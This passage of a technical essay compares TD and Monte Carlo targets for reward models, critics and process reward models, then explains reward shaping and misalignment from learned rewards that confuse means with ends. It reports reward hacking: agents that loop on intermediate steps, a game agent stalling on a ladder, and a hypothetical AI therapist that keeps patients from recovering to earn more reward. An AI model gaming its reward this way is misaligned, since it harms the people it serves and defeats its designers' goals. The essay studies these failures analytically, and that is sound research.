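The most useful experiment for comparing targets adds one term at a time, with different weights. Nikulkov ran it only on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Term | Weight | Complete answers | First halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% |
| Smoothness (TD) | 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% |
| Smoothness (TD) | 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Smoothness (TD) | 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| Lookahead (Monte Carlo) | 0.01 | 92.7% | 77.9% |
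| Lookahead (Monte Carlo) | 0.03 | 92.0% | 80.3% |
| Lookahead (Monte Carlo) | 1 | 72.8% | 68.4% |
| Both | 0.1 and 0.01 | 92.5% | 84.7% |

Either term alone can bring accuracy on first halves above 80 per cent. It is hard to tell from the finished models alone which learned from the next output and which from the final one. This counts against the idea that the bootstrapped share of the target makes a model a critic. Both models predict the score of the finished answer.

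The TD term needed a much larger weight than the lookahead term, likely because of the same lag as in the chain of three contexts. Answers could run to 1,024 tokens, and the model saw the data only once. The lookahead term avoids this lag by bringing the final score to every token immediately. Using both terms gave the best result on first halves of answers, with almost no loss on complete answers, but they beat the best single term by less than three points. That gap could be chance, since the paper reports both 51.1 and 53.4 per cent for the same standard model.

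Both terms make the reward model worse at high weights. A model that gave every token of every answer the same score would make both terms zero, but its scores wouldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Training on comparisons between answers makes the scores differ, and a heavily weighted added term overrides that effect.

In the same appendix, Nikulkov writes that accuracy on complete answers falls faster without the stop-gradient, which keeps the later output fixed. His tables, as labelled, show the opposite for the lookahead term. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy was 88.3 per cent with the stop-gradient and 90.8 per cent without it. At a weight of 1, it was 72.8 per cent with it and 83.8 per cent without. Unless he swapped the labels, this experiment does not support using the stop-gradient, and the justification for it rests on the mathematics.

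### How close the outputs come to an expectation

If an output is the expected final score, it should be right on average, its error should shrink as more of the answer appears, and that error should be unrelated to the output. Nikulkov tested all three properties separately for preferred and rejected answers.

The error shrank as answers went on, but it didn't reach zero just before the end, because the score often jumps at the final token. Before that token, the answer could still add a mistake or a correction.

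The test of the average is harder to interpret than he suggests. Early outputs were too low for preferred answers and too high for rejected ones, but a perfect predictor would show the same pattern. If two answers share an opening, the predictor must give both the same score at that point, and this score will be too low for whichever turns out better. Sorting answers by how they turned out therefore creates an apparent bias.

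The third test did find a fault. The remaining error rose with the output, so answers that scored high halfway through tended to finish even higher, and answers that scored low tended to finish even lower. For example, an answer scored one point above average halfway through might finish a point and a half above. The early outputs were too close to the average, and the model could have made better use of the text it had already processed. Its outputs therefore only approximate expected final scores.

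### The same model as a critic

If a reward model's intermediate outputs estimate its final score, engineers may not need a separate critic. Nikulkov tried this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that normally trains a critic alongside the language model. He froze one reward model, then used its last output as the reward and its earlier outputs in place of a critic's estimates.

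Peak memory per processor fell from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes (27 per cent), and the time per training step fell from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds (19 per cent). A separate reward model, trained on largely different data, gave the resulting language model scores comparable to those of a model trained with ordinary PPO. The estimates were useful from the start, whereas an ordinary critic needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate.

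The direct comparison of finished language models used a different version from the one that saved time. This version kept the reward model frozen and trained a small adapter on top of it to act as the critic. Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, judged pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts and saw each pair in both orders. It preferred the adapter version for 33.7 per cent of prompts and ordinary PPO for 34.3 per cent, a difference well within chance (p = 0.85). For the rest, it called a tie or changed its choice with the order. The result is compatible with a true difference of up to about five points in either direction. The adapter version saved as much memory but took 2 per cent longer per step, which Nikulkov attributes to an inefficient implementation.

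These runs also set λ to 1, so PPO compared the critic's estimate with the actual final score and never substituted an estimate for that score. With this setting, an inaccurate critic makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. A run with no critic would show how much the frozen estimates contributed. All the PPO results come from one base model and one preprint.

### When the labels come from outside

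In these experiments, the model supplied its own final score. The comparison is cleaner when each text has a known class, because the Monte Carlo target then does not depend on the learner's predictions. Maystre and colleagues trained their text classifiers with λ-targets, which reduce to the true class when λ is 1.

The best λ for each dataset, chosen by testing on held-out texts, was between 0.8 and 0.98. For medical abstracts it was 0.95. A typical abstract has 270 tokens, so the true class has a weight of 0.95^269, about one millionth, in the target for the first token. Nearly all of that target comes from the classifier's own later predictions. Ten tokens before the end, the true class has a weight of about 0.6.

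After four tokens, this classifier put 33.7 per cent of the abstracts in the correct category out of 23, compared with 30.5 per cent for a classifier trained on the true class throughout. For posts from 20 internet newsgroups, the figures were 33.4 and 27.7 per cent. On complete texts, any gains were below one point, and the ordinary classifier was slightly ahead on newsgroup posts, at 89.0 per cent to 88.5. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, so small differences are more credible here than in most of this work.

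On the abstracts, λ = 1 was not the best setting at any text length. Bootstrapping affected the classifier's accuracy, but the classifier still predicted the class of the complete text.

Maystre and colleagues also trained a verifier for school maths problems. They had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 7,473 problems and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem where they could. Given only the first eight tokens of each solution, the verifier trained with λ-targets ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70 per cent of the time. A verifier trained only on outcomes did clearly worse at that point.

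These early scores save computation. One can start twice as many solutions as needed, stop after ten tokens, and finish only the half with the better scores. For the same accuracy, this took 23 to 33 per cent fewer tokens than finishing every solution. The result comes from one set of problems and one model with half a billion parameters. The text classifiers had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

Nikulkov adapted the λ-target to preference data to compare it with his own two terms. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 71.7 per cent on first halves, against 84.7 for his method. He reports one setting for the λ-target, with λ at 0.95 and a weight of 0.1. His own smoothness term reached 61.1 per cent at that weight and 82.1 at a weight of 3, so the λ-target might have come much closer to his method with a heavier weight.

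### Robots and the chance of success

A robot that tries to put a bowl on a plate gets one label at the end, success or failure. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a model to estimate the chance of success from the few most recent camera images. They call the model eVTA₀, after the ventral tegmental area, the midbrain region whose dopamine neurons Maes and colleagues silenced in rats. With one reward at the end and no discounting, this estimate equals a critic's value, although they use it as a reward.

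Their argument for TD targets is about noise. Suppose a robot holding a bowl succeeds six times in ten from that moment. Monte Carlo targets are then 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose also that the next image shows, with equal probability, either a firm grip, from which the robot succeeds nine times in ten, or a slipping one, from which it succeeds three times in ten. TD targets are then 0.9 or 0.3. They have the same average, 0.6, but a variance of only 0.09. The missing 0.15 is the uncertainty that remains after the next image, which is 0.09 for the firm grip and 0.21 for the slipping one, or 0.15 on average. In general,

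variance of the outcome = variance of the next probability + average variance that remains

so a TD target can't be noisier than a Monte Carlo target, provided that the later estimates are correct.

Wu and colleagues trained one model with each kind of target and compared them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Measure, averaged over four groups of tasks | TD targets | Monte Carlo targets |
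|---|---|---|
| Do scores rise during a successful demonstration? (1 is best) | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Do scores fall when the demonstration runs backwards? (1 is best) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Do scores separate successes from failures? (1 is best) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Squared error of the last score (0 is best) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The TD model does much better on the first two measures, while the Monte Carlo model does slightly better on the last. This fits their training targets. At the last moment of an attempt, both models have the outcome as their target, so TD has no advantage there. The Monte Carlo model gave high scores throughout a successful attempt, including the opening moves, when the robot could still have failed.

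A score can rise without being a correct probability. If a robot almost always succeeds at a task, the right estimate is high from the first image and has little room to rise. For a demonstration played backwards, nobody knows the right probabilities, since no robot ever moved that way. None of the four measures tests whether a robot succeeds six times in ten from the moments that score 0.6. Researchers could test this in a simulator by restarting from the same moment many times.

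The model takes its TD targets from a slowly updated copy of itself, and its estimates got worse overall when the copy changed less often. Wu and colleagues also gave failed attempts a label above 0 if they resembled successful ones, so the labels don't depend only on whether an attempt succeeded.

In separate simulations, the TD model's scores served as rewards for training a robot, whose success rate rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points depending on the group of tasks. The comparison with Monte Carlo targets covers only the four measures in the table, so it doesn't show which model's scores would train a robot better. It also comes from one preprint and one benchmark.

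### Scoring the steps of a solution

Process reward models score each step of a written solution. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their labels need only show whether the step is correct, not whether the solution is on the right path. These can differ, for example when a student correctly expands a bracket that she should have left alone. A model trained on step labels should give that step full marks, but a critic should lower its estimate because students who expand the bracket often get lost afterwards.

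Some process reward models are instead trained on the kind of targets used for critics, so they estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes one trained on about 200,000 solutions, with Monte Carlo estimates for unfinished solutions as targets. Usually, a language model completes the same unfinished solution several times, and the estimate is the fraction of completions with correct answers. If six of ten are correct, the target is 0.6.

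Averaging ten outcomes also reduces noise. With a true chance of 0.6, the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.024, below the 0.09 of the TD targets in the robot example. The target contains none of the learner's own estimates, so it isn't affected by their errors either. This method requires nine extra completions for every opening, which is practical for short texts. A real robot can't return to exactly the same grip ten times, and bootstrapping is most useful in cases like this, where the same situation can't be repeated.

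*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trains a process reward model with TD targets. In one test, the model was used to choose among many generated solutions to each of 500 maths problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the chosen solution was correct for 58.4 per cent of problems, compared with 56.2 per cent for an ordinary process reward model, a difference of 11 problems. In another comparison, with a Llama model and 128 solutions per problem, the ordinary model did better, with 44.4 per cent correct compared with 43.2. On a second set of problems, the TD model led by about two percentage points.

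These results may be weak evidence about bootstrapping. The target for a step is its reward plus a discounted later estimate from the model, clipped to between 0 and 1. With the paper's settings, a correct step receives a reward between 1 and 2. The later estimate is never negative, so the total is at least 1 and is clipped to exactly 1. An incorrect step receives a penalty of up to 10, so its target is 0 unless the penalty is smaller than 1. If the software follows these formulas, the one-step-ahead targets are mostly ordinary step labels, and the model's own estimate rarely affects them.

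Zhang and colleagues also used their reward model to train eight language models, which reached higher average scores than when trained with the alternatives. But they combined its scores with an automatic check of the final answer, while they used the ordinary process reward model's scores alone. The smallest language model averaged 10.8 per cent with the combination, 10.7 with the answer check alone and 2.5 with the ordinary process reward model alone, so most of the benefit in that case came from the answer check. Isolating the effect of TD would require combining the ordinary model's scores with the answer check too.

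Nikulkov tested his method on a related task, finding the first wrong step in a solution, with a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. It scored 44.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a benchmark for this task, while the best comparable model without step labels scored 43.2. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model of similar size trained with step labels, scored 73.5, though it also started from a base model specialised in mathematics. When Nikulkov trained his own model on general preference data instead of maths solutions, with the same two added terms, its score fell by 21 points to 23.7, a much larger difference than its lead of less than two points over the best comparable model.

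## Using a prediction as a reward or as an estimate of return

Nikulkov's frozen reward model supplied both the reward and the critic's estimates. The two differ in two ways, even when the same rule trains both. First, the correct output of a critic depends on what the agent will do next. Second, an agent adds up and maximises its rewards, whereas a critic's output only guides or corrects its learning.

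### The right answer changes with the policy

Suppose a path forks. The left branch ends in an outcome worth 10, and the right branch ends in one worth 0. An agent that chooses at random gets the 10 half the time, so a correct critic outputs 5 at the fork. If the agent learns to go left eight times in ten, the correct output rises to 8, and if it learns to always go left, the correct output is 10. The outcomes are still worth 10 and 0, so a reward model that scores them correctly needs no retraining.

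A new policy can also cause errors in a reward model by producing outcomes unlike any in its training data. The model would have scored those outcomes wrongly under the old policy too, whereas the critic's estimate of 5 was correct for the old policy and is wrong for the new one.

An engineer who treats an old critic as a fixed standard can hold an agent back. Suppose another path leads to a guaranteed reward of 6. The fork is worth 5 for the random agent, but 10 for an agent that has learned to go left. If the engineer froze the critic while the agent was still random and rewarded it for choosing the path with the higher critic output, the agent would keep taking the path worth 6.

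Some critics estimate the optimal value, which is the return under the best possible policy. At the fork, this value is 10 from the start because it doesn't depend on the agent's current habits. It still depends on the surroundings. If a fallen tree blocks the left branch, the optimal value at the fork drops to 0, even though the outcome behind the tree is still worth 10.

The salivation predictor also depends on policy. When someone gives up biscuits, the sight of an open tin stops leading to food, so the predictor's output for that sight should fall, even though the innate label for a biscuit in the mouth stays the same.

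### Paying for a prediction

Suppose a delivery robot is standing at the right door. Handing over the parcel takes one step and ends the task. The robot succeeds nine times in ten and gets a reward of 10. Otherwise it drops the parcel and gets nothing. A correct critic therefore outputs 9 at the door and 7 in the hall, where the value is lower because the robot sometimes fails to find the door. The robot's battery lasts for ten more steps.

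To encourage the robot, an engineer rewards it at every step with the critic's output for its current position, in addition to the delivery reward. Standing at the door for ten steps now gives a reward of 90, while a successful delivery is still worth only 10. The table gives the average undiscounted total reward for three plans. In the last column, the added reward is instead the change in the critic's output, with the output counted as 0 once the task has ended.

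| Plan, starting at the door | Delivery reward only | With the critic's output added at every step | With the change in the critic's output added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the parcel at once | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Wait until the battery dies | 0 | 90 | −9 |
| Pace between the door and the hall until the battery dies | 0 | 80 | −9 |

The middle column counts the same parcel several times. Even the robot that delivers immediately gets 9 for being about to deliver and then an average of 9 for delivering. The robot that waits gets ten rewards for a parcel it never delivers.

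A critic used in the normal way can't cause this, because its output enters the TD error as a difference. Waiting at the door produces an error of 9 − 9, or 0. A successful delivery produces 10 − 9, or 1, and a dropped parcel produces 0 − 9, or −9. The errors from deliveries and drops average zero over many attempts.

### Paying for the change in a prediction

In the last column of the table, delivering at once again beats waiting by 9, as it does with the delivery reward alone. This is an instance of a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It concerns reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and let the extra reward for moving from s to s′ be

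F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then the same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward. If γ is 1, the task must also have a final state that the agent can't leave and that gives no further reward, every policy must reach that state with probability 1, and the state's potential must be 0. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of another form changes the best policy in at least one task, so an engineer who uses one has to know something more about the task.

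The reason is a cancellation, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out for a task that stops after N steps. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the extra rewards add up to

γᴺ × Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

The agent can't change the first situation, so that term affects all its plans equally. But it can influence the last one, so Φ has to be 0 wherever the task stops. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If γ is 0.9 and the potential beforehand is 0, the agent receives 100 + 9 = 109 for the first ending and 900 for the second.

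A time limit counts as an ending too. If the engineer forgot to reset the potential to 0 when the robot's battery died, the rewards for waiting would total 0, the same as for delivering. With γ at 0.9 and no battery limit, each step of waiting gives a reward of 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and these rewards add up to −9 after discounting if the robot waits forever.

Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In a simplified version, each move gives a reward of −1 and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3, so one move forward and one back give a total reward of 1. If moving back also carried a penalty of 3, the total would be −2.

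The theorem allows any potential, but some speed up learning more than others. Klassen points out that if Φ were the optimal value, the optimal values in the modified task would all be 0 and learning would be easy. A critic that only roughly estimates the optimal values can still help. Grześ adds that the potential may change during training under fairly mild conditions, so a critic that is still learning could supply it.

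Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. So when an engineer rewards a learner for the change in a prediction, the prediction acts as an initial estimate of value.

### Feedback that confuses means with ends

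The engineer with the delivery robot added a prediction to the reward deliberately. People who judge an agent's behaviour can do the same without noticing, because they tend to approve of whatever seems likely to lead somewhere good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards of the form

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × optimal value

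where β, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how far the learned reward confuses the two. Rescaling the learned reward or adding a constant makes no difference. In their setting the agent acts forever and tries to maximise its average reward per step, and a situation's value is the total reward above that average that follows from it.

Their example has three situations, illustrated here by a truffle hunter. The reward is 0 for searching, −1 for digging, and M for having a truffle in hand. On each day of searching, the hunter finds a promising spot with probability ε. After a day of digging, she can lift out the truffle and start searching again, or leave it and keep digging.

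With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the best policy is to search, dig once and lift out the truffle. This takes 102 days on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a day. Digging forever earns −1 a day, and no policy does worse. Digging still has a high value because a truffle comes next. Its value is 97.06 higher than that of searching, and the value of holding the truffle is 99.03 higher than that of searching.

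Now suppose β is 0.03. The learned reward for digging is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97.06, or about 1.94, and the reward for the truffle stays close to 100. Digging forever then earns about 1.94 a day, while a full cycle earns about 1.00, so an agent that maximises the learned reward never lifts out a truffle. With these numbers, the agent switches to digging forever when β passes about 0.02.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state example, if β always stays above some minimum, however small, then for large enough M and small enough ε every policy that maximises the learned reward gets a true average of −1. They expect the same trouble in other tasks where an agent can't collect large rewards often but can repeat valuable intermediate steps at will. They leave a theorem about such tasks to future work.

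A second theorem describes how the confusion can arise. Suppose people compare pairs of single moves that start from the same situation. In the model, they judge each move by its reward plus the optimal value of the situation it leads to, but the usual training method assumes that they judge by reward alone. Because both moves start in the same place, only the values of their destinations influence the choice, and training fits those values as rewards. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the situations, the learned reward equals the optimal value plus a constant, so β is 1. With longer clips of behaviour, the learned reward mixes reward and value.

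The theorem assumes that people know the optimal values perfectly, and Marklund and colleagues concede that their formula is probably too strict for real feedback. The best evidence that something similar happens in practice comes from video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained by other researchers on a learned reward, that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The learned reward gave the agent reward for being on the top rung, even though the rung was a means of reaching the key.

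A language model can't collect extra reward by stalling partway through an answer if the reward model scores each finished answer only once. It could if an engineer added up scores for every token. An answer of 200 tokens that each scored 0.8 would total 160, twice as much as an equally good answer half as long. The same problem can arise in systems that work with one person for months. The extended version of the paper describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI therapist is rewarded for each short success and a cured patient stops coming, it will get the most reward by never asking the patient to resist for more than a minute.

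One remedy is for the training method to represent people's expectations separately from rewards. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a grid with a treasure in one corner. People prefer a path towards the treasure to one away from it, even if neither reaches it. He recommends scoring each path by its rewards plus the value of its last square, and learning both the rewards and the values from people's choices. This corrects the mistaken assumption, but a small error in separating the two could still matter, since an error of 2 or 3 per cent was enough in the truffle hunter example.

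A method that knows how situations follow one another can also work backwards from values to rewards. The true reward for digging is its value, minus the value of what comes next, plus the average daily reward, which gives 97.06 − 99.03 + 0.97 = −1.

People's feedback may instead express how good an action is compared with the best one available. In the extended version, Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues (2024) studied rewards equal to this difference, called the optimal advantage, and noted that they leave the optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues' theorem explains why, because the optimal advantage is on average the true reward plus the change in optimal value. The best action then has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward, so an agent can't accumulate positive reward by repeating a loop. But the agents Knox and colleagues trained performed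 poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### Feedback and forecast in one signal

In Byrnes's circuit, the valence signal can be a prediction as well as a label. Suppose the signal is 5 throughout a thirty-second climb upstairs to get a sweater, and 5 again once the sweater is on. A learner that treated the whole signal as reward and added it up would count a hundred 5s for the climb and one for the sweater.

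The predictor itself does not have this error, because the switch never adds the label to the later output. The target is 5 at every moment on the stairs, however long the climb takes, so stopping halfway gains nothing.

The person also loses nothing by stopping halfway, because the toy circuit has no discounting. The sweater supplies the next label whether the person arrives in ten seconds or an hour, so something else has to keep the person moving. Being cold might supply negative labels, or the innate circuit might override the prediction after a long wait, as Byrnes suggests it did with the fear on the ladder.

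The switch doesn't protect other learners that use the same signal. In Byrnes's theory, positive valence also leads a person to keep thinking a thought and to act on it. If positive valence by itself strengthened the habit of thinking about the sweater, the habit would get stronger every 0.3 seconds while the person stayed on the sofa. If only increases in valence strengthened the habit, a steady daydream would not strengthen it. The mouse recordings by Campbell and colleagues favour the second possibility, since the dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in the prediction.

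Laughing at a remembered joke gets past the switch in another way, because the override is genuine even though predictions of arousal and calm helped to trigger it. So a joke heard once can produce a positive label every time the person remembers it, much as the robot at the door kept getting reward from one parcel.

Whether this counts as double counting depends on what the innate reward is for. If laughing is good in itself, ten laughs are better than one, and the high output for the thought of the joke is correct. If laughter evolved because it helped people play together, someone laughing alone in bed gets the reward without the play. Marklund and colleagues mention that biologists often explain inborn desires for food and play as means to reproduction that evolution made rewarding. So an innate reward can be a true reward for the animal's learning even when, in terms of fitness, it is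 a means mistaken for an end.

Some loops of this kind have an external check. Thinking about crackers makes the mouth water, but it can't put food on the tongue, so the innate circuit eventually supplies a label of 0. Laughter doesn't need an external event. Jokes do get less funny with repetition, perhaps because the arousal predictor stops responding to a familiar surprise, but the switch would play no part in that.

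### Preferences as critic outputs

If innate rewards are only rough stand-ins for what evolution favoured, they may also be a poor guide to what a person wants. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an online essay that its author considers consistent with Byrnes's theory, proposes that people's preferences are mostly the outputs of a critic. A critic can learn to assign a value to any concept the brain can represent, including concepts such as freedom that nobody is born able to detect. The essay suggests that when people say they value freedom, their critic gives the concept a high value.

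The direct evidence covers much simpler cases, such as mice learning that a light comes three seconds before food. The essay also cites monkeys whose dopamine neurons responded to advance information about a drink, although the information couldn't change how much they got. Its author acknowledges that nobody has such data on abstract ideas. If the proposal is right, the designers of a brain-like AI could adjust what it values by changing the connections into its critic. They would still have to decide what it should value and keep those values from shifting later.

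A commenter objects that he doesn't prefer heroin, even though it would greatly excite his reward system. He thinks his avoidance of it is stored in the actor, the part of the brain that selects actions, and reflects his life history, so someone who extracted only his reward circuitry would wrongly conclude that he wanted the drug. The essay's author replies that the critic also evaluates the consequences a person foresees, and that its output is very low for withdrawal and a life of scrounging for the next dose. If those consequences didn't come to mind, the decision would rest on the expected pleasure alone.

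The heroin example is a good argument against equating preferences with innate rewards, but the essay doesn't equate them. The example is weaker against critic outputs, because a critic that has learned about addiction can assign the drug a low value even though the innate reward would be large. When the commenter claims what his critic would do after he tried heroin, he is describing a critic with different training. That critic would also be estimating a different future, since the value of a first dose depends on what the person does afterward, just as the value of the fork depends on which branch the agent takes.

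A harder problem for the essay is that a critic can give several outputs for the same act. Byrnes points out that someone can like golf when thinking about it in one way and dislike it when thinking about it in another. In a smoker who is trying to quit, the critic might give a high output for "a cigarette with coffee" and a low one for "starting again after three months". A theory that identifies preferences with critic outputs has to explain which of the two is the smoker's preference.

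Critic outputs also combine means with ends. The essay includes useful subgoals, such as writing one function of a larger program, and suggests that they may lie on a continuum with what people ordinarily call values. This is reasonable in a theory of how people choose, because a programmer does want to finish the function. But if an engineer used those outputs as rewards for an AI system, the system could get more reward by writing functions forever than by completing the program.

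Marklund and colleagues begin their paper with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The critic's output is higher for vegetables in both cases. The assistant could ignore the difference if it only had to predict her next order, but not if it plans her meals, because she might be happier with a healthier ice cream if she is eating vegetables for her health.
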